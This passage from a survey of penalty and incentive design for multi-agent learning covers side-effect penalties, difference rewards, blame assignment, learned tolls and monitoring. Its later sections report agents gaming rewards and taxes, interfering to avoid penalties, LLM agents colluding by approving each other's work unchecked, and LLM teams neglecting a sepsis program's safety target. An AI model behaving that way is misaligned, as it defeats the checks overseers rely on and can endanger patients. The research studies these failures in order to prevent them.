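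Hiding rivals' prices would probably work less well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which sellers that saw only their own last price colluded more robustly, even with unfamiliar rivals.

Penalising reactions can also discourage useful behaviour. A seller that lowers its price because a rival has become cheaper is competing, but CURB penalises it as if it were retaliating. In Harvest, the same penalty would discourage agents from fining those that overeat, which was how the envious agents saved the apples. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest that the designer define undercutting to include only harmful patterns, but someone would again have to specify the harm in advance. CURB needs no central platform, but each seller has to install a penalty that removes nearly all of its extra profit, and few would do so unless a regulator required it.

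## Penalties on side effects, and who is charged for them

Most of the penalties covered so far work only if the designer specifies the harm in advance. A designer who rewards a kitchen robot for cooking quickly may never think to penalise it for leaving the fridge open. The designer can still discourage this by making the robot's reward depend partly on what others can achieve afterwards, or by penalising the robot for changing its surroundings. But both methods can give an agent a reason to interfere with what others do. When several agents cause harm together, the designer also has to decide how much to penalise each one.

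### Counting what others can still achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, describe an agent that finishes its task and then leaves the environment to others. Only this agent learns, while the others follow fixed policies. The agent receives its own reward, weighted by $\alpha_1$, at every step. At the last step it also receives

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

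Here $s'$ is the state it leaves behind, $V(s')$ is an estimate of the total reward another agent can expect from there, and $P(V)$ is the probability the designer assigns to that estimate. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much weight the other agents get.

This formula averages over the other agents. One variant counts only the lowest $V(s')$, which protects whoever is worst off. Another counts each $V(s')$ only up to its value in the starting state, so the agent loses reward for harming others but gains none for helping them. Suppose two agents will later fetch a toy, and each loses 1 per step of walking. If the first agent's own walking is ignored, each variant favours a different place for the toy:

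| Where the agent leaves the toy | Value to the two others | Average | Worst-off | Harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | −4 and −10 | −7 | −10 | **−7** |
| Closer to the first | −1 and −11 | **−6** | −11 | −7.5 |
| Closer to the second | −7 and −8 | −7.5 | **−8** | −8.5 |

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same split in a grid where six agents wanted to play with a doll.

They also tested the averaging formula in four kitchen scenes. In three, a cook with an ordinary reward made the next cook's task impossible, for example by letting the food in the fridge spoil. The considerate cook took one or two extra steps and didn't delay the next cook. In the fourth scene, it turned on the oven for the next cook, which took one step and saved two. A rival version estimated the future by assuming it would be the next cook. It had no peanut allergy, so after using peanuts it wiped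 the kitchen but didn't disinfect it, and the next cook, who was allergic, still couldn't work.

A caring coefficient can be too large. In another grid, two agents needed the only key to a factory, one after the other. With a coefficient of zero, the first agent left without returning the key. With a small positive coefficient, it returned the key on its way out, losing little or no reward. With a large one, it also carried materials to the factory for the second agent, which lowered the two agents' average reward.

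Caring about one agent can also lead an agent to interfere with another. In a third grid, a neighbour loses 20 in reward when anyone walks through its garden. An agent with a caring coefficient of 1 for the neighbour walks round the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it builds a fence, which lowers its own reward by 50, because keeping a later walker out is now worth 200 to it. The fence forces that walker to take the longer route too.

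The method needs a reasonable estimate of what others want, and a wrong one can make the agent harm them. The agent may also never finish its task, because the extra term is applied only at the end. If each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, working forever gives a total discounted penalty of 10, which is better than finishing with a penalty of 30.

### Penalising changes to the surroundings

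A designer who cannot estimate what others want can penalise change itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a reward of

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ is a fixed weight.

An obvious measure is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline. But some tasks require irreversible actions, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. After the first of these, the penalty is already at its maximum, so further damage adds nothing. Relative reachability instead counts the states that the agent can no longer reach as easily:

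$$d_{RR}(s;\, s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states, and $R(s; x)$ is 1 if $x$ is the current state, less if $x$ is several steps away, and 0 if the agent can never reach $x$. In one test, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it aside, so the penalty is larger.

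Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use side goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, changes the reward to

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could earn on side goal $i$ after action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose doing nothing leaves two side goals worth 6 and 4, while pushing a crate into a corner leaves them worth 6 and 1. The penalty is then $0.3\lambda$. The side goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects, probably because the same damage hinders many different goals.

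The weight $\lambda$ has a ceiling of 1 in their tests. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, because the episode ends and the agent can no longer pursue any side goal. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent therefore never finishes. The designer can start there and lower $\lambda$ until the agent does useful work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a successor that adjusts this weight while the agent runs.

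### The sushi on the conveyor belt

The choice of baseline determines whether these penalties prevent interference or cause it. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner, while the agent's only task is to reach a goal square.

Suppose the baseline is the starting state, in which the dish is full. Once the diner eats the sushi, the agent can never return to a state with a full dish, so it is penalised as if it had caused the loss. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which needs no extra steps. With this baseline, agents penalised for lost reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In a similar test by Turner and colleagues, an agent using a starting-state version of their method blocked a pallet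 on its way to a person.

A better baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner eats the sushi in that case too, so there is no penalty to avoid. But this baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Under most of the penalties, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

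Both problems disappear if the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalised only once for each change. To catch delayed damage, the program has to simulate what follows from each action, and this can still miss some harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that must open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the predicted damage when it opens the door. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore recommend a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the beginning, although that baseline led agents to put the vase back on the belt.

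Their 2020 study also gives a test for any added reward. The designer removes the task reward and checks whether any policy earns more from the added reward than the default course of action does. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere. Their own method rewards the agent for remaining able to do random future tasks. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. It never did with a baseline that counted future tasks only as far as the default course of action would have allowed them. When neural networks estimated the reward, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

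Defining "doing nothing" can be difficult. If a car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes and the coffee inside spills anyway, so spilling the coffee adds no penalty. In a group, a robot that stops in a doorway is doing nothing, but it blocks everyone. The baseline also includes whatever others do by default, whether they are eating their own lunch or overfishing. All of these experiments had one learning agent in a small grid, so they don't show how the penalties would work when the other agents also learn.

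### Four cars on one road

These penalties apply to what a single agent changes, but the harm often comes from many agents together. Suppose four cars share a road and each is delayed by 4, for a total of 16. With only three cars, each would be delayed by 3, for a total of 9. The fourth car therefore adds 7 to the total, which is its own delay of 4 plus an extra 1 for each of the other three drivers.

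The 3 is an external cost because the driver's decision imposes it on people who had no say in it, as *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains. The driver already bears the other 4, so a charge of 3 makes the driver take the whole 7 into account. The economist Arthur Pigou proposed such charges in 1920.

Now add a side road where the delay is always 6. With no charge, all four drivers stay on the main road. The table compares four ways of charging for its delay, where each driver's loss includes the driver's own delay:

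| Who pays for delay on the main road | Loss to each of the four drivers there | Cars that stay | Total delay on both roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every driver there, for all of it | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Every driver there, in equal shares | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Only drivers at fault | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Every driver there, for the delay that driver adds | 7 | 3 | **15** |

The full charge drives away too many cars, because each driver still loses 9 when only three are left. Splitting the delay equally changes nothing, since each share equals the delay the driver already suffers. A fault rule, like the ones for racing collisions, doesn't apply because no driver broke a rule. Only the charge for added delay leads to three cars on the main road, which gives the lowest possible total. With four cars, the losses of 7 each add up to 28, more than the actual delay of 16, so this charge is a way to change behaviour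 rather than to divide the actual delay among drivers.

### The same charge as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, the charge for added harm is called a difference reward:

$$D_i = G(s, a) - G(\text{without agent } i)$$

where $G$ is the reward of the whole group. For the four cars, $D_i = -16 - (-9) = -7$. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call a general version of it "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film. They prove that it never puts an agent at odds with the group. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so a change in its behaviour raises $D_i$ exactly when it raises $G$.

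A common reward for all agents has the same property, but it hides each agent's own contribution, as in Cleanup. Subtracting the second term removes much of the noise that the other agents' actions add.

Wolpert and Tumer illustrate what happens without such charges. Suppose six drivers split equally between two routes and each takes 83 minutes. Then a shortcut opens between the routes. The first driver to use it saves 2 minutes but delays the other five by a total of 28 minutes. The others have reason to follow, and in the new equilibrium everyone takes 92 minutes. Charging the first driver for that 28-minute delay would have kept them off the shortcut. In simulated data networks, routers that sent each packet along its own lowest-cost path had costs up to 32% higher than routers trained with approximate difference rewards.

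*Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) compares several rewards in a game where 50 or 100 tourists choose among five sections of a beach. With 50 tourists, a section visited by $x$ of them is worth $x e^{-x/3}$, which is highest at three visitors. The whole beach is worth most when three tourists visit each of four sections and the other 38 share the fifth. If tourists receive the value of their own section, one of the 38 gains about 1.05 by moving to a good section, even though the move lowers that section's value by 0.05. With the difference reward, the same move earns −0.05, so the tourist stays.

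The game also had a second aim, an even mix of two types of tourist. Several outcomes were therefore Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome was better on one aim without being worse on the other.

| Reward | Optimal outcomes found, 50 tourists | Optimal outcomes found, 100 tourists |
|---|---|---|
| Own section | 0 of 12 | 0 of 19 |
| Whole beach | 0 of 12 | 0 of 19 |
| Whole beach, with a potential favouring the middle section | 10 of 12 | 0 of 19 |
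| Difference reward | **12 of 12** | **16 of 19** |

In a second test, nine agents controlled electricity generators. They settled and adapted to a generator failure fastest when trained with difference rewards. An earlier genetic algorithm averaged 4.2% lower costs and 6.8% lower emissions, but it would have had to start again after a failure.

The designer must work out what would have happened without each agent. This is easy in the beach example, where a formula gives the answer, but harder when the other agents would have behaved differently in that agent's absence. Road tolls have a related weakness. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) points out that a fixed toll equal to the external cost is right only for the traffic the planner expected.

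Difference rewards can also be combined with cost limits. In one version of their method, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues use difference rewards to encourage agents to cover landmarks and multipliers to keep collisions down.

### When nobody's absence would have helped

Suppose two robots stand in a corridor that either one alone would block. Removing one leaves the corridor blocked, so a penalty for the harm each robot adds is zero for both. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) measures an agent's contribution by how much the group would have gained if that agent alone had acted as well as possible, which is also zero for each robot. Applied to the pair, the same measure gives the full harm but doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

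A milder version of the problem arises whenever each additional agent adds less harm than the one before. If $N$ robots in a corridor cause harm of $\ln(N + 1)$, ten robots cause 2.40, but removing one reduces the harm by only 0.10. Charging each robot for the harm it adds therefore accounts for only about 40% of the total.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use harm of this shape and divide all of it among the robots. Their method, RECON, has four steps:

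1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the harm $R_N$ from all the plans together.
3. The program divides that harm into individual penalties.
4. Each robot plans again. Its task still comes first, and it uses the penalties to choose among plans that serve the task equally well.

To divide the harm, the program asks how low robot $i$ could have brought it by changing only something relevant, such as the size of the shelf it carries. With $R_N^*$ as the greatest possible harm, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot $i$ pays

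$$B_i = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R_N, \qquad b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_N^* + R_N - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\right)$$

Suppose the harm is 6 out of a possible 10. Two robots are carrying large shelves through a corridor, and either could have reduced the harm to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf. A third robot is elsewhere and has no influence on the harm. Then $b$ is 7, 7 and 5, and the robots' penalties are 2.2, 2.2 and 1.6. These add up to 6, but the third robot receives over a quarter of the total. If each robot were penalised only for the harm it could have prevented, the penalties would be 4, 4 and 0. RECON therefore lies somewhere between dividing the harm equally and penalising each robot only for avoidable harm.

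In simulations of underwater robots, a kitchen and a warehouse, RECON caused less harm than difference rewards or an adapted version of the considerate reward, even when only the most-blamed half of the robots replanned. In a test on a map where some harm was unavoidable, two real robots used a version of RECON that learns to predict penalties for situations outside the original plans.

| Method | Harmful states, two real robots | Minutes for 100 simulated robots: underwater | Kitchen | Warehouse |
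|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 40% | – | – | – |
| Considerate reward | 47% | 1.1 | 121 | 9 |
| Difference reward | 39% | 2.9 | 174 | 10 |
| RECON | – | 4.0 | 205 | 12 |
| RECON with learned predictions | **10%** | 5.7 | 288 | 19 |

Computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots, so the method is practical for large groups. However, the version with the best results took about twice as long or more to compute than the considerate reward.

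The comparison is weak evidence against difference rewards in general. As printed, the rival formula compares the actual harm with the worst the robot could have caused, not with what would have happened without the robot. The considerate reward was also designed for agents that take turns, not for agents that act at the same time.

RECON still requires the designer to define harm, because the monitor must be given a model of it from the start. It also assumes that robots never affect each other's movements or task rewards, so it doesn't cover the jammed doorway or most other interference, where the harm is that one agent stops another from doing its task.

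## Penalties that are learned or adjusted while agents run

RECON and the other charges in the previous section need a formula for harm, and even a designer who has one may not know how agents will respond to a charge. Some researchers therefore use a program that finds incentives by trial and error, learn the reward from judgements of whole episodes, or penalise agents only after an alarm during operation. With these methods, the designer does not have to choose each penalty by hand but still chooses what the program measures, and agents can exploit whatever those measurements leave out.

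### Searching for tolls in a simulation

Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinating the Crowd*, put one learning process inside another. A program picks incentives, such as road tolls, and adds them to the agents' rewards in a simulation. The agents train until their behaviour settles. The program then scores the result and picks new incentives. The score is

$$J = R - k\,\Psi$$

where $R$ measures how well the whole system works, $\Psi$ is the total that the incentives pay to the agents, and $k$ is a weight. Fines make $\Psi$ negative, so with a positive $k$ the program counts the revenue from fines as a gain.

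This can distort the search. Take the apple game in which a lone grabber earns 5, and let $R$ be the group's harvest:

| Fine | Harvest | Fines paid | Score with k = 0 | Score with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | **6.5** |
| 2.5 | 6 | 0 | **6** | 6 |

With $k = 1$, the program prefers the fine that one agent keeps paying to the fine that stops the grabbing.

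Every trial requires a full training run, so Mguni and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which needs few trials. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and next tries the setting that looks most promising. This works best when similar incentives produce similar behaviour. Mguni and colleagues argue that they do, but in the apple game a fine slightly above 1 can raise the harvest from 2 to 5. Trials of smaller fines alone would have shown no benefit.

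In a model of part of London's road network, with 8 junctions and 13 roads, the program found three roads to toll after 150 trials, and the agents' total return rose significantly. Each trial can be long, since the researchers show agents training for 6,000 iterations. The program aimed to spread traffic evenly over certain roads, which is only a proxy for short journeys and would be a poor goal if those roads were a motorway and a narrow lane.

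In another test, 2,000 agents moved towards attractive places and avoided crowded ones, as taxi drivers might. The learned incentives made their distribution match the designer's target almost exactly.

The theory covers only Markov potential games. Adding incentives can take a game out of this class, although Mguni and colleagues state that it never does. For example, if two agents with no other rewards received the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors as incentives, no single function could measure what each gains by changing its policy.

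### A tax planner that learns alongside the taxpayers

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, trained the designer and the agents together. In their simulated economy, 4 or 10 agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for income, and some earn more per house than others. The designer is a planner that sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every 100-step tax year, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The planner's reward is based either on the agents' average utility, with more weight on the poor, or on equality multiplied by total production.

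Training the planner and the agents at the same time is unstable, because taxes change what the agents should do and badly trained agents give the planner misleading feedback about its taxes. Agents that face high labour costs and taxes before they can earn much may learn not to work, much as early penalties discouraged the factory agents from exploring. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced labour costs gradually, then taxes. The first taxes were largely random, so that agents learned to cope with many rates. The planner began to optimise only after about 30 million steps, and it failed to improve when it started too early.

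In a simple one-step economy, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that is optimal there. In the larger economy it did better than the formula:

| Agents on the open map | Gain in weighted utility | Gain in equality × production |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

With four agents, the highest rates fell on middle incomes, between 39 and 160 coins, and the rates from 160 to 510 were low. Under such a schedule, agents can lower their total tax by shifting income between years, which Zheng and colleagues call tax gaming. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10% on the rest. An agent that earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in total, while one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 50. High earners in the simulation learned to shift income this way, but not under a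 version of the US federal schedule, whose rates rise with income. The planner's taxes gave the best results despite the gaming.

Charges on one agent also affected others. Only the most skilled builder earned enough to reach the second-highest tax bracket, but raising that bracket's rate lowered the incomes of the two least skilled agents, because the builder bought less wood and stone and prices fell.

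Agents in this economy could not hide income, emigrate or lobby. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's advantage depends on agents not being able to respond in these ways, and on how the designer defines welfare. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the tax rates to real economies.

A learning planner can also change the kind of incentive it uses. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that could reward or penalise players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, though doing either reduced its own return. It first rewarded cooperation. As cooperation spread, these rewards reduced its return more, and it switched to penalising defection, which by then was rare.

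*LLM-ALSO* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, in which a language model proposes changes to potential-based shaping during training. The program continues training from a saved point both with and without each change, and adopts the change only if it passes this comparison. The language model can choose only shaping terms of a set form, whereas in the racing experiments a language model wrote whole reward functions. The potentials may depend on stored training data, so the equilibria are not guaranteed to stay the same.

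### Learning the reward from whole episodes

A tax planner needs an environment where it can collect and redistribute rewards. Caftory and colleagues' multi-agent reward prediction (MARP) instead replaces the agents' rewards with the output of a neural network. MARP uses comparisons between episodes of Harvest. A program calculates a group measure, such as efficiency, for each episode and marks the one with the higher value as better.

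The network assigns a reward $\hat{r}(o, a)$ to each combination of what an agent observes, $o$, and what it does, $a$. Adding these rewards over a sequence $x$ gives a total $s_x$. The predicted probability that $x$ is better than $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{(x,\,y)} w_{xy}\,\ln P(x \succ y)$$

where $x$ is the better sequence in each pair, and the weight $w_{xy}$ is larger when the two episodes differ more on the group measure. If the network gives the better episode a total of 3 and the worse one 2, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss, with a weight of 1, is 0.31. If it has the totals the wrong way round, the loss is 1.31. The network therefore learns to give higher rewards to behaviour that is common in good episodes. Each agent then trains on these rewards, using only its own observations.

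Caftory and colleagues tried two ways of forming the totals. In the joint-episode variant, a total covers every agent's steps in an episode. In the local-trajectory variant, it covers one agent's steps, but the agent is still judged by the whole episode. This can be unfair, because a restrained agent whose group stripped the patch ranks below a greedy agent whose group did well.

Five agents were trained with PPO, the algorithm that MAPPO extends to groups, and each was rewarded for its own apples. They learned to overharvest and never recovered, whatever settings the researchers tried. With either variant of MARP, the agents recovered and learned to harvest sustainably.

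The joint-episode network also learned to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours. Nobody programmed this rule, which matches how apples regrow. The local-trajectory network didn't learn it, yet its agents also escaped the collapse, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation. Caftory and colleagues suggest that storing episodes helps because it preserves examples from before the collapse. An older algorithm that also learns from stored experience recovered on the ordinary reward, though slowly.

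The comparison with PPO also doesn't show how much MARP's learned network adds, because MARP changed the aim of the reward as well, from each agent's own harvest to the group's. A common reward alone had already raised returns sharply in Guo and colleagues' version of Harvest. A PPO run with a common reward would have isolated the network's contribution.

Agents also neglected outcomes that the measure left out. When the researchers compared episodes by efficiency alone, equality fell steadily in the local-trajectory variant. They then ranked episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality. Under this measure, an episode with an efficiency of 0.36 and an equality of 0.95 would rank above one with 0.40 and 0.75, because its product is higher (0.34 against 0.30). The agents at first overharvested even more, but both variants eventually kept equality high without losing efficiency.

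These results come from one game and five runs per setting. The program's judgements were also exact and consistent, which human judgements would not be. A judgement on a whole episode gives little information about a brief or rare act, even a very harmful one.

### An alarm, a suspect and a penalty

Mguni and colleagues finish changing the rewards before the agents are deployed, as do Caftory and colleagues. In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) proposes a system that monitors agents while they run and penalises those that seem responsible for problems.

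To detect trouble, the program tracks a statistic $Z_t$, such as inequality between agents or the length of a queue. It keeps a running sum,

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t - \mu_0 - \delta)$$

where $\mu_0$ is the normal level and $\delta$ a margin for random variation. An alarm goes off when the sum exceeds a threshold, and the sum then returns to zero. If inequality is normally 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.25, a rise to 0.35 adds 0.10 per step and sets off an alarm at the third step. A single bad step does not.

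The program raises the threshold when the alarm rate is above a chosen target and lowers it when the rate is below. This limits false alarms, but a long period of real violations also raises the threshold, because the program cannot distinguish real alarms from false ones.

The program finds the agents responsible by looking for earlier events that help to predict the violation and linking them into chains of influence. A chain of length $m$ has weight $0.8^m$, and an agent's responsibility $\rho_i$ is its share of the total weight. If one agent's action led directly to a violation (a chain of length 1) and another's led to it through a chain of length 3, the weights are 0.8 and 0.512, so the agents' shares are 61% and 39%. Unlike charges for the harm each agent adds, these shares always add up to 100%. They measure influence, so an agent can be responsible without having broken any rule.

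Each responsible agent then loses $\lambda\rho_i$ per step for $H = 25$ steps. If an agent soon breaks the rule again, the program installs a patch that blocks rule-breaking actions. The program can also weaken communication between agents it flags as possibly colluding.

### How large the penalty must be

Alqithami gives an upper bound on the long-run share of violations,

$$\eta = \frac{\alpha H}{\lambda H - g}$$

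where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate of false alarms and $g$ is the most that an offender can gain per step. Solving for the smallest sufficient penalty gives

$$\lambda = \frac{g}{H} + \frac{\alpha}{\eta}$$

The article instead gives $(g + \alpha H)/(H\eta)$, which also divides the first term by $\eta$ and is therefore always larger. With $g = 1$, $H = 25$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a target of 10% violations, the bound requires a penalty of 0.54, while the article's formula gives 0.90.

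Neither penalty would reliably deter an offender, because the bound wrongly compares the penalty over all 25 steps with the gain from only one. An offender that gains 1 per step can gain 25 over those steps, while a penalty of 0.54 takes away at most 13.5 and a penalty of 0.90 at most 22.5. An agent with only part of the responsibility loses less. Offenders also keep what they gained before the alarm, which in the experiments came a median of 71 steps after rogue agents began to attack.

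### The patches did the work

Alqithami tested the system in two simple games. In one, agents request shares of a limited resource, and very large requests break the rule. In the other, agents must contribute a minimum to a common fund. The simulations covered 324 combinations of settings, with 10 to 100 agents, of which up to 10% were rogue. Running each combination with nine methods, ten seeds and three repetitions gave 87,480 runs.

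Compared with ordinary PPO, the full system reduced violations in 96% of the combinations. The median reduction was 11.9%, and the agents' total reward rose by a median of only 0.4%. In the resource game without rogue agents, inequality (the Gini coefficient of the allocations) fell from 0.206 to 0.203 with 10 agents but rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with 50.

When Alqithami tested the parts of the system separately in that game, the penalties had no visible effect:

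| Share of interactions that broke the rule | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.6% |
| Penalties only | 52.0% | 75.4% | 70.8% |
| Patches only | 41.1% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| Full system | 41.1% | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Hard limit on every agent | **0%** | **0%** | **0%** |

The table supports the conclusion that the whole improvement came from blocking actions, but Alqithami concludes that local penalties are enough to contain the harm. Without the assignment of responsibility, the system performed no better than PPO, presumably because it could not identify which agents to patch. When 10% of the agents were rogue and the program produced a score, it ranked a rogue agent first 97% of the time.

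A hard limit on every agent's requests prevented all violations and gave the highest total reward. Such a limit requires a rule that a program can check before each action, as this game has. The full system's advantage over PPO shrank in larger groups. With 500 agents, it reduced violations by 1.5% without rogue agents and by 4.1% when 5% were rogue.

### Language models that approve each other's work

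Designers train teams of language models with similar rewards, and many still set the penalties by hand. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains organisations of agents on a collective reward. It subtracts 0.1 per token (a word or part of one) from the reward for a turn with a malformed tool command, and adds a penalty for hiring too few agents. The weight of the hiring penalty differs between environments. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists typical failures of such rewards, including lazy agents, weights that drift when a reward has many parts, and collusion between agents that check each other.

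*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies such collusion between two agents. In each of ten episodes, both agents complete a task and then accept or reject the other's work. The rule is to accept only after reading the other's complete work log. In the main test, messages are too short to hold the log, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But the work is correct about 87% of the time, and in those cases the feedback marks the rejection as wrong. The agents remember this, and after a few episodes they accept without checking.

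A fine for accepting bad work would have to be very large. Suppose accepting earns 1 if the work is correct and loses $1 + \lambda$ if it is not, while rejecting loses 1 or earns 1. If the work is correct with probability $p$, an agent without the log does better by rejecting only when

$$\lambda > \frac{4p - 2}{1 - p}$$

| Correct work | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
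| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The fine must grow as the agents get better at their tasks, so a weight that works early in training can later be too small. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding evidence. Without the log, accepting loses 1 and rejecting earns 0, whether or not the work is correct. With the log, a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. An agent that always rejects therefore misses the reward for checking.

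After 192 training interactions of six episodes each, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. The agents' task success hardly changed, at 86.5% compared with 87%. Trained agents also mostly kept to the rule when paired with an untrained partner. They accepted without the log in 8.5% of their verdicts, compared with 72.5% for untrained agents with such a partner.

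Task success depended on a separate reward for correct work. The researchers compared versions after four of the twelve training updates, in interactions of six episodes:

| Training | Both accept without the log | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| Rewards for checking only | 25.0% | 80.8% |
| Rewards for checking and for correct work | **8.3%** | **86.7%** |

One network does both jobs, so training it only to check made it worse at its tasks.

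The method still relies on a detector, here a program that searches the messages for an exact copy of the log. In tests where the log could be sent, 36.4% of the trained agents' acceptances that the detector marked as unchecked followed a complete log in a slightly different format. Training on this detector therefore penalises some honest checks, a problem similar to the false alarms in the apple game.

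### A safety lead and no new reward

Some failures arise in teams without any change to the reward. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked language models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, which could not both be done. A single agent usually favoured safety, but a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running the same model, often did not. The team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6.

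The main reason was that no agent treated the safety of the whole program as its job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and more likely to ignore problems outside their own part. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

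In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole program, and one programmer became safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code. This combination brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. The lead alone helped with most models but gave uneven results with two, and the document alone helped only a little.

This remedy suits agents that already act safely when working alone. The agents in the checking game had a different problem, because they received feedback that following the rule was a mistake. A safety lead given the same feedback might well learn to approve unchecked work too.
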